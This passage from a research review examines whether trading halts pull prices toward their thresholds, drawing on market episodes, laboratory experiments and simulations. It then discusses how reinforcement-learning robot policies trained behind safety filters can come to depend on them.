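The near miss at 1:59 is weak evidence for or against a magnet effect at the first threshold. The staff counted it as evidence against one because prices came very close to the threshold and then moved away. But the Dow was less than 0.1% from the threshold at that point and reached it 37 minutes later. Even without a magnet effect, a price that close has about a 90% chance of reaching the threshold within half an hour, by the rough formula for a price that moves at random with a daily volatility of 3%.

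Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied traders' strategies on the New York exchange in October 1997 and found evidence consistent with a magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that demand for immediate trades rose before the halt while the supply of orders to trade against shrank. The Working Group's staff had seen no appreciable rise in trading volume before the first halt, but volume figures can miss a loss of supply because withdrawing an offer to buy produces no trade.

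In April 1998, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. They also stopped applying the 10% halt after 2:30 p.m., so that a moderate fall late in the day would no longer end trading early.

### China, 4 and 7 January 2016

China's regulator introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016, after a crash in which share prices fell 45% in three months. The halt depended on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later.

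| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

Chen and colleagues point out that on the first day the market closed only seven minutes after it reopened. On the second day it closed about one minute after reopening, and was open for only about 13 minutes in all. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days.

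When trading resumed, the index was about two percentage points from closure, and it fell that far within seven minutes. If prices moved at random, a fall that large and fast would happen about once in 10,000 tries at a daily volatility of 3%, and about once in 20 at 6%. Sellers were clearly in a hurry, and they may have feared being unable to sell until the next day. But they had also had 15 minutes to absorb bad news, and those who decided to sell would have done so at the reopening even without a second threshold. The timing therefore doesn't show whether they were reacting to the threshold or to the news.

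Jian and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping everything after the first halt of each day, so their test covers the approach to 5% but not the later fall to 7%. They used minute-by-minute prices of index futures, contracts whose value depends on a share index. As the CSI 300 neared the threshold, the futures were not significantly more likely to fall in the next minute, and their ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. Even when the index was less than one percentage point from the threshold, the futures fell in only about half of the minutes.

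The chance of a jump did rise in CSI 300 futures, by about 1.2 percentage points per minute of trading for each percentage point closer to the threshold, compared with an average chance of 1.6% per minute. A jump is an abrupt price change too large for the current level of volatility to explain. Jian and colleagues regard this rise as a magnet effect that studies of trends and volatility would miss.

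For comparison, they examined five trading days in June 2015, when there was no halt rule but the index fell more than 5% on two of the days. Distance from the imaginary threshold had no significant effect on jumps. They infer that the rule was the more likely cause of the pattern in January.

This comparison is not decisive. For the CSI 300 futures, the model's coefficient on distance was −10.9 with the rule and −4.9 without it, so jumps became more likely near the threshold in both periods. Both estimates are imprecise, and their reported significance levels suggest that a gap this large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. For futures on another index, the SSE 50, the estimated effect was larger in the period without a rule. The January estimate for the CSI 300 also rests on ten jumps, in a model with 15 explanatory variables. The rule may have had an effect, but ten jumps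 are too few to establish it.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) reports a magnet effect in the returns of both the index and individual shares. This result can be compatible with the steady odds of a fall in the futures market, because prices can fall faster without falling more often. If the price falls 0.3% in each of five minutes and rises 0.1% in each of another five, it loses 1% over the ten minutes even though it fell in only half of them.

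Their most telling result concerns shares that rose while the Chinese market collapsed. Each share also had its own daily price limit, and a few reached their upper limits. These shares accelerated toward their limits more strongly when a market-wide halt was near. In one measure, the effect was six times as strong once the index was within 3% of the threshold. Bad news about the economy would not explain a rush to buy, but buyers who expect the whole market to close have a reason to hurry. This is the most specific evidence for the lock-in theory from either day, although it comes from only a few shares, all of which reached their limits.

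Researchers have also looked for a magnet effect in prices from 2015, and found no tendency for a 5% move in the index to continue to 7%. These data are a useful baseline for large falls without a halt, but they cannot show that a halt has no magnet effect, because traders in 2015 had no closure to fear. Much of the disagreement about China arises because some studies cover days with the rule and others days without it, and because some measure how often prices fall while others measure how far.

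The studies also differ on who caused the shortage of buyers. Jian and colleagues found that trading volume rose near the threshold while the number of orders waiting at the best prices barely changed, so the pressure came from traders in a hurry. In New York in 1997, the supply of orders had shrunk as well. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, link the magnet effect both to such imbalances and to some traders knowing more than others. They conclude that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

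### Four American halts in ten days, March 2020

The current American rule was in force by 2020, and as COVID-19 spread that year, the S&P 500 fell far enough to reach the rule's first threshold, 7%, on four occasions. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading firms, gives the time of each to the second.

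| Date | Index down 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

By these times, the first halt came just over four minutes after the 9:30 opening, earlier than the six minutes Texas Public Radio reported.

The first three halts came so early in the day that there was almost no approach to the threshold to study. Index futures had fallen to their overnight limit of 5% before the market opened. On 16 March, most S&P 500 stocks had not begun trading on their main exchange when the halt came. Only the halt on 18 March followed a slide in the index during the day, which lasted about two hours.

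The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence does not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and as much as 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The index also fell further after the halt on all four halt days, which suggested to the group that prices were moving toward a level unrelated to the thresholds.

These arguments are weak. A threshold can attract prices even if some come near it without reaching it. In the earlier calculation for a price 1% above a threshold, doubling the volatility raised the chance of a hit within half an hour from 23% to 55%, which still leaves a 45% chance of a miss. The falls after each halt are not evidence about the pull of the 7% threshold either, because that threshold can halt trading only once a day and had already done so.

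The group's figures for 18 March are more useful, because that was the only American halt of 2020 with a long enough approach for a meaningful comparison. Between 12:50 and 12:55, in the last minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of securities. If people had been withdrawing their orders for fear of the halt, this number should have dropped. However, the figures cover only one day, and orders further from the best price could have disappeared unnoticed.

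#### Holding back or speeding up?

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarises a study of stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. Traders tended to avoid aggressive trading right before the four halts, which the federation considers inconsistent with a magnet effect. After trading resumed, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased.

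The federation represents exchanges, which operate the halts, so it has an interest in finding that halts work. Exchanges also made up much of the MWCB Working Group. That does not make either finding wrong, and the federation's study also found, against that interest, that people who supply orders became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks.

Writing during the crisis, Kodres reached the opposite view from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*. The price falls appeared large and seemed to accelerate toward the threshold, which Kodres took as a sign of the magnet effect. Kodres acknowledged that it was hard to say what would have happened without the halts. As in the single-stock studies, looking back from the moment a threshold was hit can by itself make prices appear to accelerate toward it.

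Both descriptions of the market could be accurate, because how fast a price falls depends on both the volume of sales and the orders waiting to buy. If sales drop by 20% but the orders waiting to buy drop by half, each remaining sale moves the price about twice as far, and the price falls about 60% faster. Researchers could therefore find that people traded less aggressively even as the price fell faster.

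Data from other countries show a similar combination. *The magnet effect of price limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, covers nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Returns accelerated substantially before the threshold, yet trading volume fell in most cases. Selection could again explain part of the acceleration, but the fall in volume is harder to explain that way. The fall is also evidence against the version of the magnet effect in which worried shareholders sell in large numbers. It fits better with buyers withdrawing, or with both sides waiting for the halt. Dong and colleagues also reproduced the main pattern in a simulated market.

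*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) uses a difference-in-differences design to study the aftermath of the American halts. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and the halts particularly encouraged purchases of stocks that had fallen hard. This fits Greenwald and Stein's prediction, though the study does not test for a magnet effect before the halt.

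### Few events, and hardly independent ones

By early 2021, according to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 had fallen 6% or more on only five days since the exchanges introduced their current price bands for single stocks. All five were between 9 and 18 March 2020, and on four of them the index went on to fall 7%, the threshold for a halt. This is weak evidence that the threshold pulls the index towards it, because a fair coin comes up heads at least four times in five tosses about 19% of the time. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight falls. Excluding those leaves only 18 March, when the index reached the threshold, and 11 March, when it turned back.

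Earlier halts also influenced later ones. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March, and the group suggests that traders had learned from the previous three halts. A trader who has been through a 15-minute pause and found buyers afterwards may be less afraid of the next one. In China, the halt on 4 January could have had the opposite effect, because anyone who had been unable to sell that afternoon had good reason to sell quickly on the morning of the 7th.

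A few events are enough to show that a pause does not always calm sellers, as in China, and that an index can come within a percentage point of its threshold and turn back, as on 11 March 2020. Estimating how much a threshold changes the chance of a halt requires many more cases in which an index nears its threshold, including those that end without a halt. The test by Chen and colleagues includes many such cases because it uses several years of S&P 500 futures data.

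Prices in both New York in 1997 and China in 2016 fell fastest before reaching the threshold that would close the market for the day, as the lock-in theory predicts. Yet in both places that threshold was the second one, so prices could approach it only after a first halt, on a day that was already going badly. A 20% fall now closes the US market for the day, and the index has not come close enough to that threshold for the MWCB Working Group to draw any conclusion. Under a rule change submitted to the SEC, the US securities regulator, in 2022, the exchanges must analyse any later market-wide halt and report on it.

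Some market-wide triggers are reached often enough to provide a larger sample, but the restrictions they impose tend to be mild. From 1990, the New York exchange restricted index arbitrage, which exploits price gaps between shares and index futures, whenever the Dow had moved 50 points from its previous close. The restriction took effect 43 times in 1990 and 1991. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets recounts that the exchange reported in 1991 that the rule had no magnet effect, although short-term volatility increased as the Dow neared the trigger. But the rule only limited the prices at which arbitrage orders could go through, and everyone else could trade as usual, so few people had a reason to rush to trade before it took effect. Exchanges reserve the halts that traders most want to avoid for extreme days, so the thresholds most likely to attract prices have the least data.

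## Laboratory and simulated markets with halts

In a laboratory, a researcher can run the same market with and without a halt rule, a comparison that exchange data don't provide. The researcher also sets the asset's value, and so can tell whether its price has fallen too far. But the traders are usually students, about ten at a time, trading for a few dollars.

### Hurrying to trade before a closure

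In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999; journal version 2001), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine markets with eight master's students in each. The students traded certificates that paid a random dividend at the end of each of three three-minute periods. The three dividends totaled $15 on average. In the middle period, two of the eight students knew more than the others about the remaining dividends.

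Three markets had no halt rule. In three others, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market until the next period. The chance of an interruption was 50% for a move of more than 5% and 90% for a move of 10% or more, and an experimenter drew a card to decide whether one occurred.

When a closure was possible, traders completed about one trade for every 23 seconds that the market was open, compared with one every 32 seconds in the other markets. The gap was clearest in the period when some traders had private information. The result held when Ackert and colleagues counted only trades before the first interruption, which makes closures and temporary halts comparable. Without this check, a busy start to each period could have produced a similar gap, because the closures left these markets open for only 88 of the 180 seconds on average.

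The traders' own accounts are consistent with this. One who faced closures described trying to "get that first trade in ASAP", and nobody who faced temporary halts reported trading sooner. This supports the lock-in theory, since only closures, the more disruptive interruption, made people hurry.

However, the hurry did not noticeably drive prices to the threshold. Closures and temporary halts occurred about equally often, and prices were no further from the certificates' true value than in markets without a rule. This is probably because both buyers and sellers hurried. A magnet effect requires most of the hurry to come from one side, as when many people hold a falling stock and few want to buy it.

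### Mistakes that a pause made worse

Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002) later tested whether a halt can stop a price move that has no good cause, in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*. They again ran nine markets with 72 traders in all, this time with 15 periods each. A certificate paid between $3.50 and $6.50, averaging $5. In each period there was a 50% chance that two traders knew the exact payment, but the others could not tell whether anyone did.

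The table covers only periods in which nobody had private information. The price should have stayed near $5 in those periods, but traders sometimes mistook an ordinary trade for one based on private information and followed it. A 10% price move could trigger a halt, which could stop the mistake from spreading.

| Rule | Trades at least 10% away from $5, in the later periods | Periods in which traders overreacted, out of 24 |
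|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 4.9% | 0 |
| Closure until the next period | 10.7% | 1 |
| 30-second halt | 52.3% | 7 |

Temporary halts occurred in nine of the 24 periods. In seven of these, the price then moved further from $5 or stayed near the level that had triggered the halt. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave traders time to dwell on irrelevant information and convince themselves that someone had private information. The rule may also have contributed, because after a halt it measured further moves from the last price before the halt. If trading stopped at $5.60, traders may have taken $5.60 as the new normal price.

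The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because trades in the same market influence one another and a single early mistake can account for many of them. Ackert and colleagues ran only three markets under each rule. When they compared market averages, the difference between temporary halts and no interruptions narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. They also found no significant effect on the speed of trading, so they did not clearly replicate the hurried trading in their earlier study.

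### When a pause brings useful news

During a halt in either of these experiments, traders could learn only what they worked out for themselves. In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, a working paper from New York University Abu Dhabi, Magnani and Munro (2018) let news continue to arrive during halts. Their 80 students, in groups of four, played 55 rounds of a game based on Bernardo and Welch's model of a market run.

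Each player held one asset and decided only when, if ever, to sell it. The first to sell received 8 points, the next 6, then 4, then 2. In half the rounds, anyone still holding the asset at the end received 20 points. The other half ended in a forced sale at whatever prices were left. Every four seconds, the players saw a public signal about which ending was coming. In some sessions the signal was right 67.5% of the time, and in others only 53%.

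As a group, the players did best if nobody sold early, but each wanted to be ahead of the others if a forced sale was coming. If π is the chance of a forced sale, holding on while everyone else does too is worth

20 × (1 − π) + 5 × π

because the average price in a forced sale is 5. This is more than the 8 points from selling first until π reaches 80%. A player who expects to be last in the queue would get 2 points in a forced sale instead of 5, and should sell once π reaches 67%. In practice, the first sale came when π averaged only about 58% with good signals and 52% with poor ones. Holding on at 58% was worth 11.3 points if the others held on too, and 9.6 even for someone who would be last. Magnani and Munro suggest that dislike of risk may explain the early selling.

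In sessions with a halt rule, the market froze for ten seconds if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first, which was long enough for two more signals to arrive. Both were right 46% of the time when signals were good, but only 28% of the time when they were poor. The two poor signals contradicted each other about half the time.

With good signals, the halt rule did not significantly change the time of players' first sale, and the share of available points that players kept rose by 6.7 percentage points. With poor signals, players first sold about three seconds earlier than without the rule, and the share fell by 5.6 percentage points. The halt therefore helped when it gave players a good reason to wait. In the second half of the rounds, the gain with good signals persisted, but the loss with poor signals shrank to 2.4 percentage points and was no longer statistically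 significant. Players may need experience before they stop rushing to sell.

One of Magnani and Munro's results is only weak evidence against a rush to sell. With poor signals, players first sold at about the same level of π whether or not there was a halt rule. But a poor signal moves π only from 50% to 53%, so selling three seconds sooner would hardly change the level at which they sold.

Good signals can also concentrate selling after the halt. In one round, more bad news arrived during the halt and raised the chance of a forced sale above 95%. Two players sold as soon as the market reopened. They were right to sell, but a real market might not have absorbed the orders easily.

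### A trigger that changes what the asset is worth

Trading halts rarely pay anyone directly, but the triggers in some bank bonds can. A contingent convertible bond turns into shares when the bank is in trouble, which reduces the bank's debt. Depending on the terms, the conversion can take value from existing shareholders and give it to bondholders, or the reverse. Banks have used accounting figures as the trigger, but some economists have proposed using the share price because it reacts faster.

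Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, tested the proposal in 34 sessions with 424 students. In the six sessions with an automatic trigger, ten traders exchanged shares whose true value was between $2 and $8. A median price below $5 in a period triggered a conversion, which lowered the value of each share by $2 in one half of the session and raised it by $2 in the other half. Converting when the true value was above $5 counted as an error, as did not converting when it was below $5.

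Suppose a conversion occurs if a share's price falls below $5. If the share is worth $5.50 and the conversion would take away $2, both expectations are self-fulfilling: traders who expect no conversion pay about $5.50, so none occurs, while traders who expect one pay about $3.50, which triggers it. If the conversion adds $2 instead, a share worth $4.80 has no stable price. Traders who expect the conversion will pay up to $6.80, but any price of $5 or more prevents it, leaving the share worth only $4.80.

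Without a trigger, prices settled about 20 cents below true value. With one, the errors were concentrated near the threshold:

- When a conversion would hurt shareholders and the true value was between $5.00 and $5.59, they caused an unnecessary conversion 67% of the time.
- When a conversion would benefit them and the true value was in the same range, they caused one only about 8% of the time.
- When it would benefit them and the true value was between $4.40 and $4.99, so that a conversion was due, they failed to cause it 58% of the time.

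Traders thus often triggered the conversion that hurt them and often failed to trigger the one that paid them. Some of the unnecessary conversions would have happened anyway, since a share worth $5.10 would normally have traded at about $4.90. But the same people faced the same threshold in both halves of a session, so the consequences of a conversion clearly affected how often they caused one.

The pattern makes sense because no single trader controlled the price. As a group, shareholders who stood to gain $2 a share wanted the price to stay below $5. But each of them wanted to buy more shares before the gain arrived, and that buying pushed the price up. Incentives to reach a trigger may therefore have little effect when many people have to cooperate to reach it. A single large trader, such as one of the investors who bought Shenzhen stocks at their upper limit, does not need that cooperation.

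Davis and colleagues had no bondholders in their experiment, so they could not test the most obvious form of exploitation, in which bondholders sell shares to drive the price down and force a profitable conversion. They cite two earlier experiments in which researchers paid some traders to push prices in a chosen direction, and even a sizable number of such traders found it difficult. That is mildly reassuring about markets where other traders know roughly what the asset is worth, but it is little evidence about a trader with far more money than everyone else.

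This trigger affected prices much more directly than the halts that Ackert and colleagues tested. A conversion changes the asset's value by a known amount, so anyone who expects one immediately offers a different price. Traders may disagree about whether a halt makes the asset worth less, because it changes when they can trade. The mechanism in Chen and colleagues' model falls between these two, because a halt there lowers the price by changing who is willing to hold the stock.

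#### Replacing the automatic trigger with a person

In other sessions, students acting as regulators saw the median price and decided whether to convert, earning money for correct decisions. They made errors over a wider range of true values than the automatic trigger did. When a conversion would benefit shareholders and the true value was between $5.00 and $5.59, they converted unnecessarily half the time.

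Davis and colleagues then let traders bet on the regulator's decision, using tickets that paid $1 if a conversion occurred. In theory, the regulator should be able to infer from the ticket price whether the share price already includes an expected conversion. This worked far from the threshold, but in this range the tickets traded at an average of 52 cents, from which the regulator could infer almost nothing.

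In a follow-up, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that regulators made fewer errors than an automatic trigger when a conversion hurt shareholders, but more errors when it benefited them. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes this experiment, which had 18 sessions and 234 volunteers. In one version, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the true value. Traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew it, which led to frequent errors when the regulators did not.

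### Simulated traders who follow fixed rules

Computer simulations can include many more traders than laboratory experiments, but the programmer has to specify how the traders behave. A simulation provides evidence about how traders respond to a halt only if the programmer did not build those responses in.

In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) simulated 1,000 traders of a stock with a true value of 10,000. Each trader chose prices from a mixture of that value, the recent price trend and random noise. To cause a crash, Mizuta and Yagi turned 15% of orders into mistaken sales for a fixed period, and they made traders sell automatically after large losses. None of the traders knew that a halt or price limit existed, so none could rush to trade before it took effect or hold back to avoid it.

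When the rules were too loose to take effect, the price fell by about 2,054 on average. A halt or limit that allowed a move of 100 over 10,000 time steps reduced the fall to 315. Part of this reduction came from the simulation's design, because the mistaken sales and the automatic selling ran on a clock that kept going during a halt. In a real crash, sellers might still want to sell when trading resumed.

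The difference between the price limit and the halt arose from how orders accumulated and was not programmed in. If the price limit moved down before old orders expired, unfilled sell orders piled up at each successive limit and kept the price from recovering. This did not happen with a halt. With a limit of 200 over 1,000 steps, the average fall was 2,194, slightly deeper than when the rules had no effect. A trigger can therefore worsen a fall even if nobody anticipates it, and a researcher who saw only the prices might mistake this for a magnet effect.

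In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues simulated a market with built-in price limits and reproduced the acceleration before the March 2020 halts. They emphasise changes in market conditions and shifts in traders' behaviour as causes. Their assumptions are therefore enough to produce the pattern, but other assumptions, such as buyers withdrawing, might produce it too.

A simulation can also mislead if it holds behaviour fixed while the rule changes. In *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) generated orders with the same statistical patterns as real orders for 43 Shenzhen stocks in 2003. They were interested in a 2012 proposal by the Shanghai exchange to let shares with risk warnings rise by at most 1% a day but fall by up to 5%. On the next trading day after the announcement, 106 of 110 such shares fell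 to their existing lower limit, and the exchange later dropped the proposal.

In the simulation, such lopsided limits drove prices toward zero. But the model places each order at a fraction of the distance to the limit, so a tighter upper limit automatically makes eager buyers less aggressive than eager sellers. Real buyers might have adapted. Shareholders, at least, reacted before the rule existed, as the sharp fall in 2012 shows.

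### Traders that learn

A simulation in which traders learn from their own profits while facing a halt would provide the closest link between market evidence and learning systems. Work on price limits comes close to this. In *Examining the effectiveness of price limits in an artificial stock market*, Yeh and Yang used genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly copies, combines and alters the rules that have worked best. They found that suitable limits reduced volatility and kept prices closer to true value. In *Do price limits hurt the market?* (2013), they found that limits also delayed price adjustment and interfered with trading, to a degree that depended on how tight the limits were.

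Yeh and Yang (2012), in *Can learning affect the effectiveness of price limits?*, compared traders that learned by genetic programming with two simpler kinds, "zero-intelligence" and "zero-intelligence-plus". The same price limits had different effects depending on how the traders learned, which fits the earlier finding that Q-learning and evolution strategies respond differently to an override. But the reported effects are on the market as a whole, and they do not establish whether any trader learned to seek the limit, avoid it or hurry to trade as the price approached it.

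Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train traders in simulated markets. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) reproduced realistic price patterns with such traders in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, and *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses graphics processors to train many high-frequency traders at once. However, no published simulation appears to test whether reinforcement-learning traders exploit a trading halt.

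Such a test could train separate groups of traders with a halt at 7%, a halt at 10% and no halt, then compare where selling speeds up. Giving some traders large holdings would show whether they learn to hold back from selling while small traders learn to sell sooner. The halts would have to be common during training, because an agent that learns only from reward has to experience halts before it can learn to respond to them.

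## Training experiments with safety filters and fallback controllers

Engineers can test directly whether a robot's trained policy depends on its safety filter by freezing the policy and comparing its performance with the filter on and off. Exchanges can't run the same kind of test on a trading halt, because they can't rerun the day without it.

A drop in performance when the filter is removed does not by itself show that a policy learned to rely on it, because a good filter may help any policy. In one of the docking tasks that Hamilton and colleagues used, policies trained without a filter docked in 47% of attempts on their own and in 60% with a filter running, though they could not have learned to rely on one. A thorough test therefore also includes policies trained without the filter.

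### Switching at the last moment or correcting early

A *simplex* filter hands over completely to the fallback controller, at the last moment when this can still keep the system safe. A minimal-correction filter adjusts the policy's own actions instead, and often starts earlier. Many minimal-correction filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

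Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second each second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. A simplex filter does nothing until the wall is about 1 metre away, and then brakes as hard as it can. With α at 1 per second, a barrier filter limits the robot's speed in metres per second to its distance from the wall in metres, so it starts to slow the robot at 2 metres and allows 0.5 metres per second at half a metre.

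Either filter also needs a way to tell which states are safe. For an *explicit* filter, engineers work out the set of safe states beforehand. An *implicit* filter simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed action, and blocks the action if the simulation ends badly. Implicit filters are easier to build but need more computation at each step.

### Docking with and without the filter

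In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues tested for dependence by training 880 agents in 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and reward, with ten random seeds per combination. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent happens to try. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions and docking it in three.

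The table gives success rates for proximal policy optimization (PPO) with an implicit simplex filter. PPO is a widely used policy gradient method that learns from the actions of its current policy.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training? | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
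| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, policies trained without a penalty performed excellently with the filter on but worse with it off. A penalty reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. In 3D docking, policies trained with a penalty did equally well with and without the filter, so they had not become dependent on it. But the 3D policies trained without a penalty were mediocre in both conditions, so the penalty may have helped mainly by making the task easier to learn. The pendulum policies did not depend on the filter, because by the end of training they never triggered it.

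The fall from 92% to 34% is the result for one combination of algorithm, task and filter. With an explicit simplex filter, the same algorithm on the same 2D task produced policies that docked almost as often without the filter as with it. However, these policies had a different problem that their success rate did not reflect.

| How the policies trained | Success with the filter | Success without it | Steps that broke a speed limit without it |
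|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |

Policies in the third row still reached the dock without the filter, but they broke a speed limit on two thirds of their steps, which a test of docking success alone would have missed. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke a limit on half their steps, so the filter is not the main cause. In both cases, the training reward gave the policies no incentive to keep to the limits. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than a filter during training. They got their most consistent results by training without a filter and penalising violations, which is an option only where crashes in training are acceptable.

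Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's action in the training data instead of the policy's proposal, so that the agent would learn from the action actually taken. Pendulum policies trained this way with PPO lasted the full 200 steps with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per episode, but fell after 65 steps on average without it. Policies trained the same way with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, balanced the pendulum equally well with and without the filter. They suggest that the filter's steering kept PPO from trying other actions near the limits.

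PPO agents docked successfully earlier in training with minimal-correction filters, but simplex filters gave higher returns from the same amount of experience. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the higher returns to the simplex filters' late handover, which lets the agent explore more on its own and collect more varied data. They recommend explicit simplex filters for training policies that should later work without a filter.

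### How much depends on the random seed

Hamilton and colleagues found that some policies became dependent while others trained in the same way did not. An average success rate of 34% could mean that all ten policies docked about a third of the time, or that three or four docked almost always and the rest never did. The standard deviation they report for success, 0.47, would be the same in both cases, because any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 34% has that standard deviation.

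If dependence is close to all-or-nothing, an average over ten policies has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference between 34% and 46% in the first table is too small to show that the penalty helped in 2D. The fall from 92% to 34% is more reliable because it compares the same ten policies in two conditions.

An engineer therefore can't clear a training method by testing one policy. The policy that will run on the robot needs its own test, and if it passes, it doesn't matter that another seed would have failed.

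### Why a policy trained behind a filter can collide almost every time

Gadipudi and colleagues found much stronger dependence in November 2026. In their hardest simulated task, three robots start on a circle and each must reach the opposite side, so their paths cross among four obstacles. A minimal-correction filter adjusts all the robots' actions together. The researchers wanted policies that could later work without the filter, because it needs every robot's position and plan, and its calculations take a third of the available time once there are 20 robots.

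Policies trained with SAC behind this filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. Every robot still reached its goal, so here too a count of completed tasks would have missed the collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure partly to *action aliasing*, a problem that Markgraf and colleagues analysed, in which a filter gives many unsafe proposals the same result. They point out that this can lead the learner to overvalue unsafe proposals. Suppose two robots are heading straight for each other. One proposes to drive straight ahead, but the filter makes it swerve. The robot goes on to collect a return of 10, and the learner credits this to driving straight ahead, which would have caused a crash worth −100 without the filter.

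Proposing the swerve also returns 10, so the learner has no reason to prefer it. The learner's estimates are never exact, and if it values driving straight at 10.5 and swerving at 10, it shifts the policy toward driving straight. Without the filter, a crash would soon correct this. With the filter, the next attempt to drive straight also ends in a swerve and returns 10 again, which may bring the estimate back to 10 but never near −100. Driving straight toward the goal is also the best action in most other situations, which probably makes the policy more likely to propose it here.

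Because the filter keeps the robots apart, the training data also contain almost no examples of them about to collide. When the policy runs without the filter, a small error can bring two robots closer than they ever came in training, and the policy has not learned how to recover.

Gadipudi and colleagues address the two problems separately. They avoid aliasing by using implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that the robots executed, so it never attributes the result of one action to a different, proposed action. They fill the gap in the data by generating artificial situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to one another and moving closer, so no robot has to enter these situations during training. They compute how the filter would correct a simple controller in each situation, and train the policy to imitate the corrected action.

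| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation of the filter | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning and imitation of the filter | 0% | 7% |
| Imitation of the filter only | 0% | 2% |

All of these policies were trained with three robots and run without the filter. Learning only from executed actions removed most collisions in the familiar setting, which supports the aliasing explanation. It did not help with 16 robots, which kept getting into situations missing from the training data. Imitating the filter helped in both settings, whichever algorithm the robots used. It probably counters aliasing as well, because it trains the policy directly on which action to take when a collision is near.

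The complete method produced no collisions in 1,800 test episodes across six settings when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Robots whose policies observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded settings, because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew teams of three and five small quadrotors with no filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

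They also prove a limit on how much damage imperfect imitation can do. Suppose a robot never approaches an obstacle faster than the filter would allow by more than ν. If it starts safely, it can never go further past its safety margin than

ν / α

With ν at 0.1 metres per second and α at 2 per second, the limit is 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. The result applies to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the corresponding limit is looser, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

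Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more common with PPO than with SAC, but the 98% collision rate came from SAC. In Hamilton's docking tasks, SAC barely learned to dock, partly because the rewards were tuned for PPO, so those tasks are weak evidence of whether SAC would become dependent. Neither family of algorithms can be assumed to avoid dependence.

### Making an intervention cost more than it earns

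Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which penalises interventions and any move that brings a robot too quickly toward an obstacle. With a single robot, CBF-RL did nearly as well as their method. In the three-robot task with four obstacles, its policies collided in 44% of episodes without the filter, and only 11% of the robots reached their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing brings a robot toward some obstacle, so the penalty discouraged useful movement without making the policies safe.

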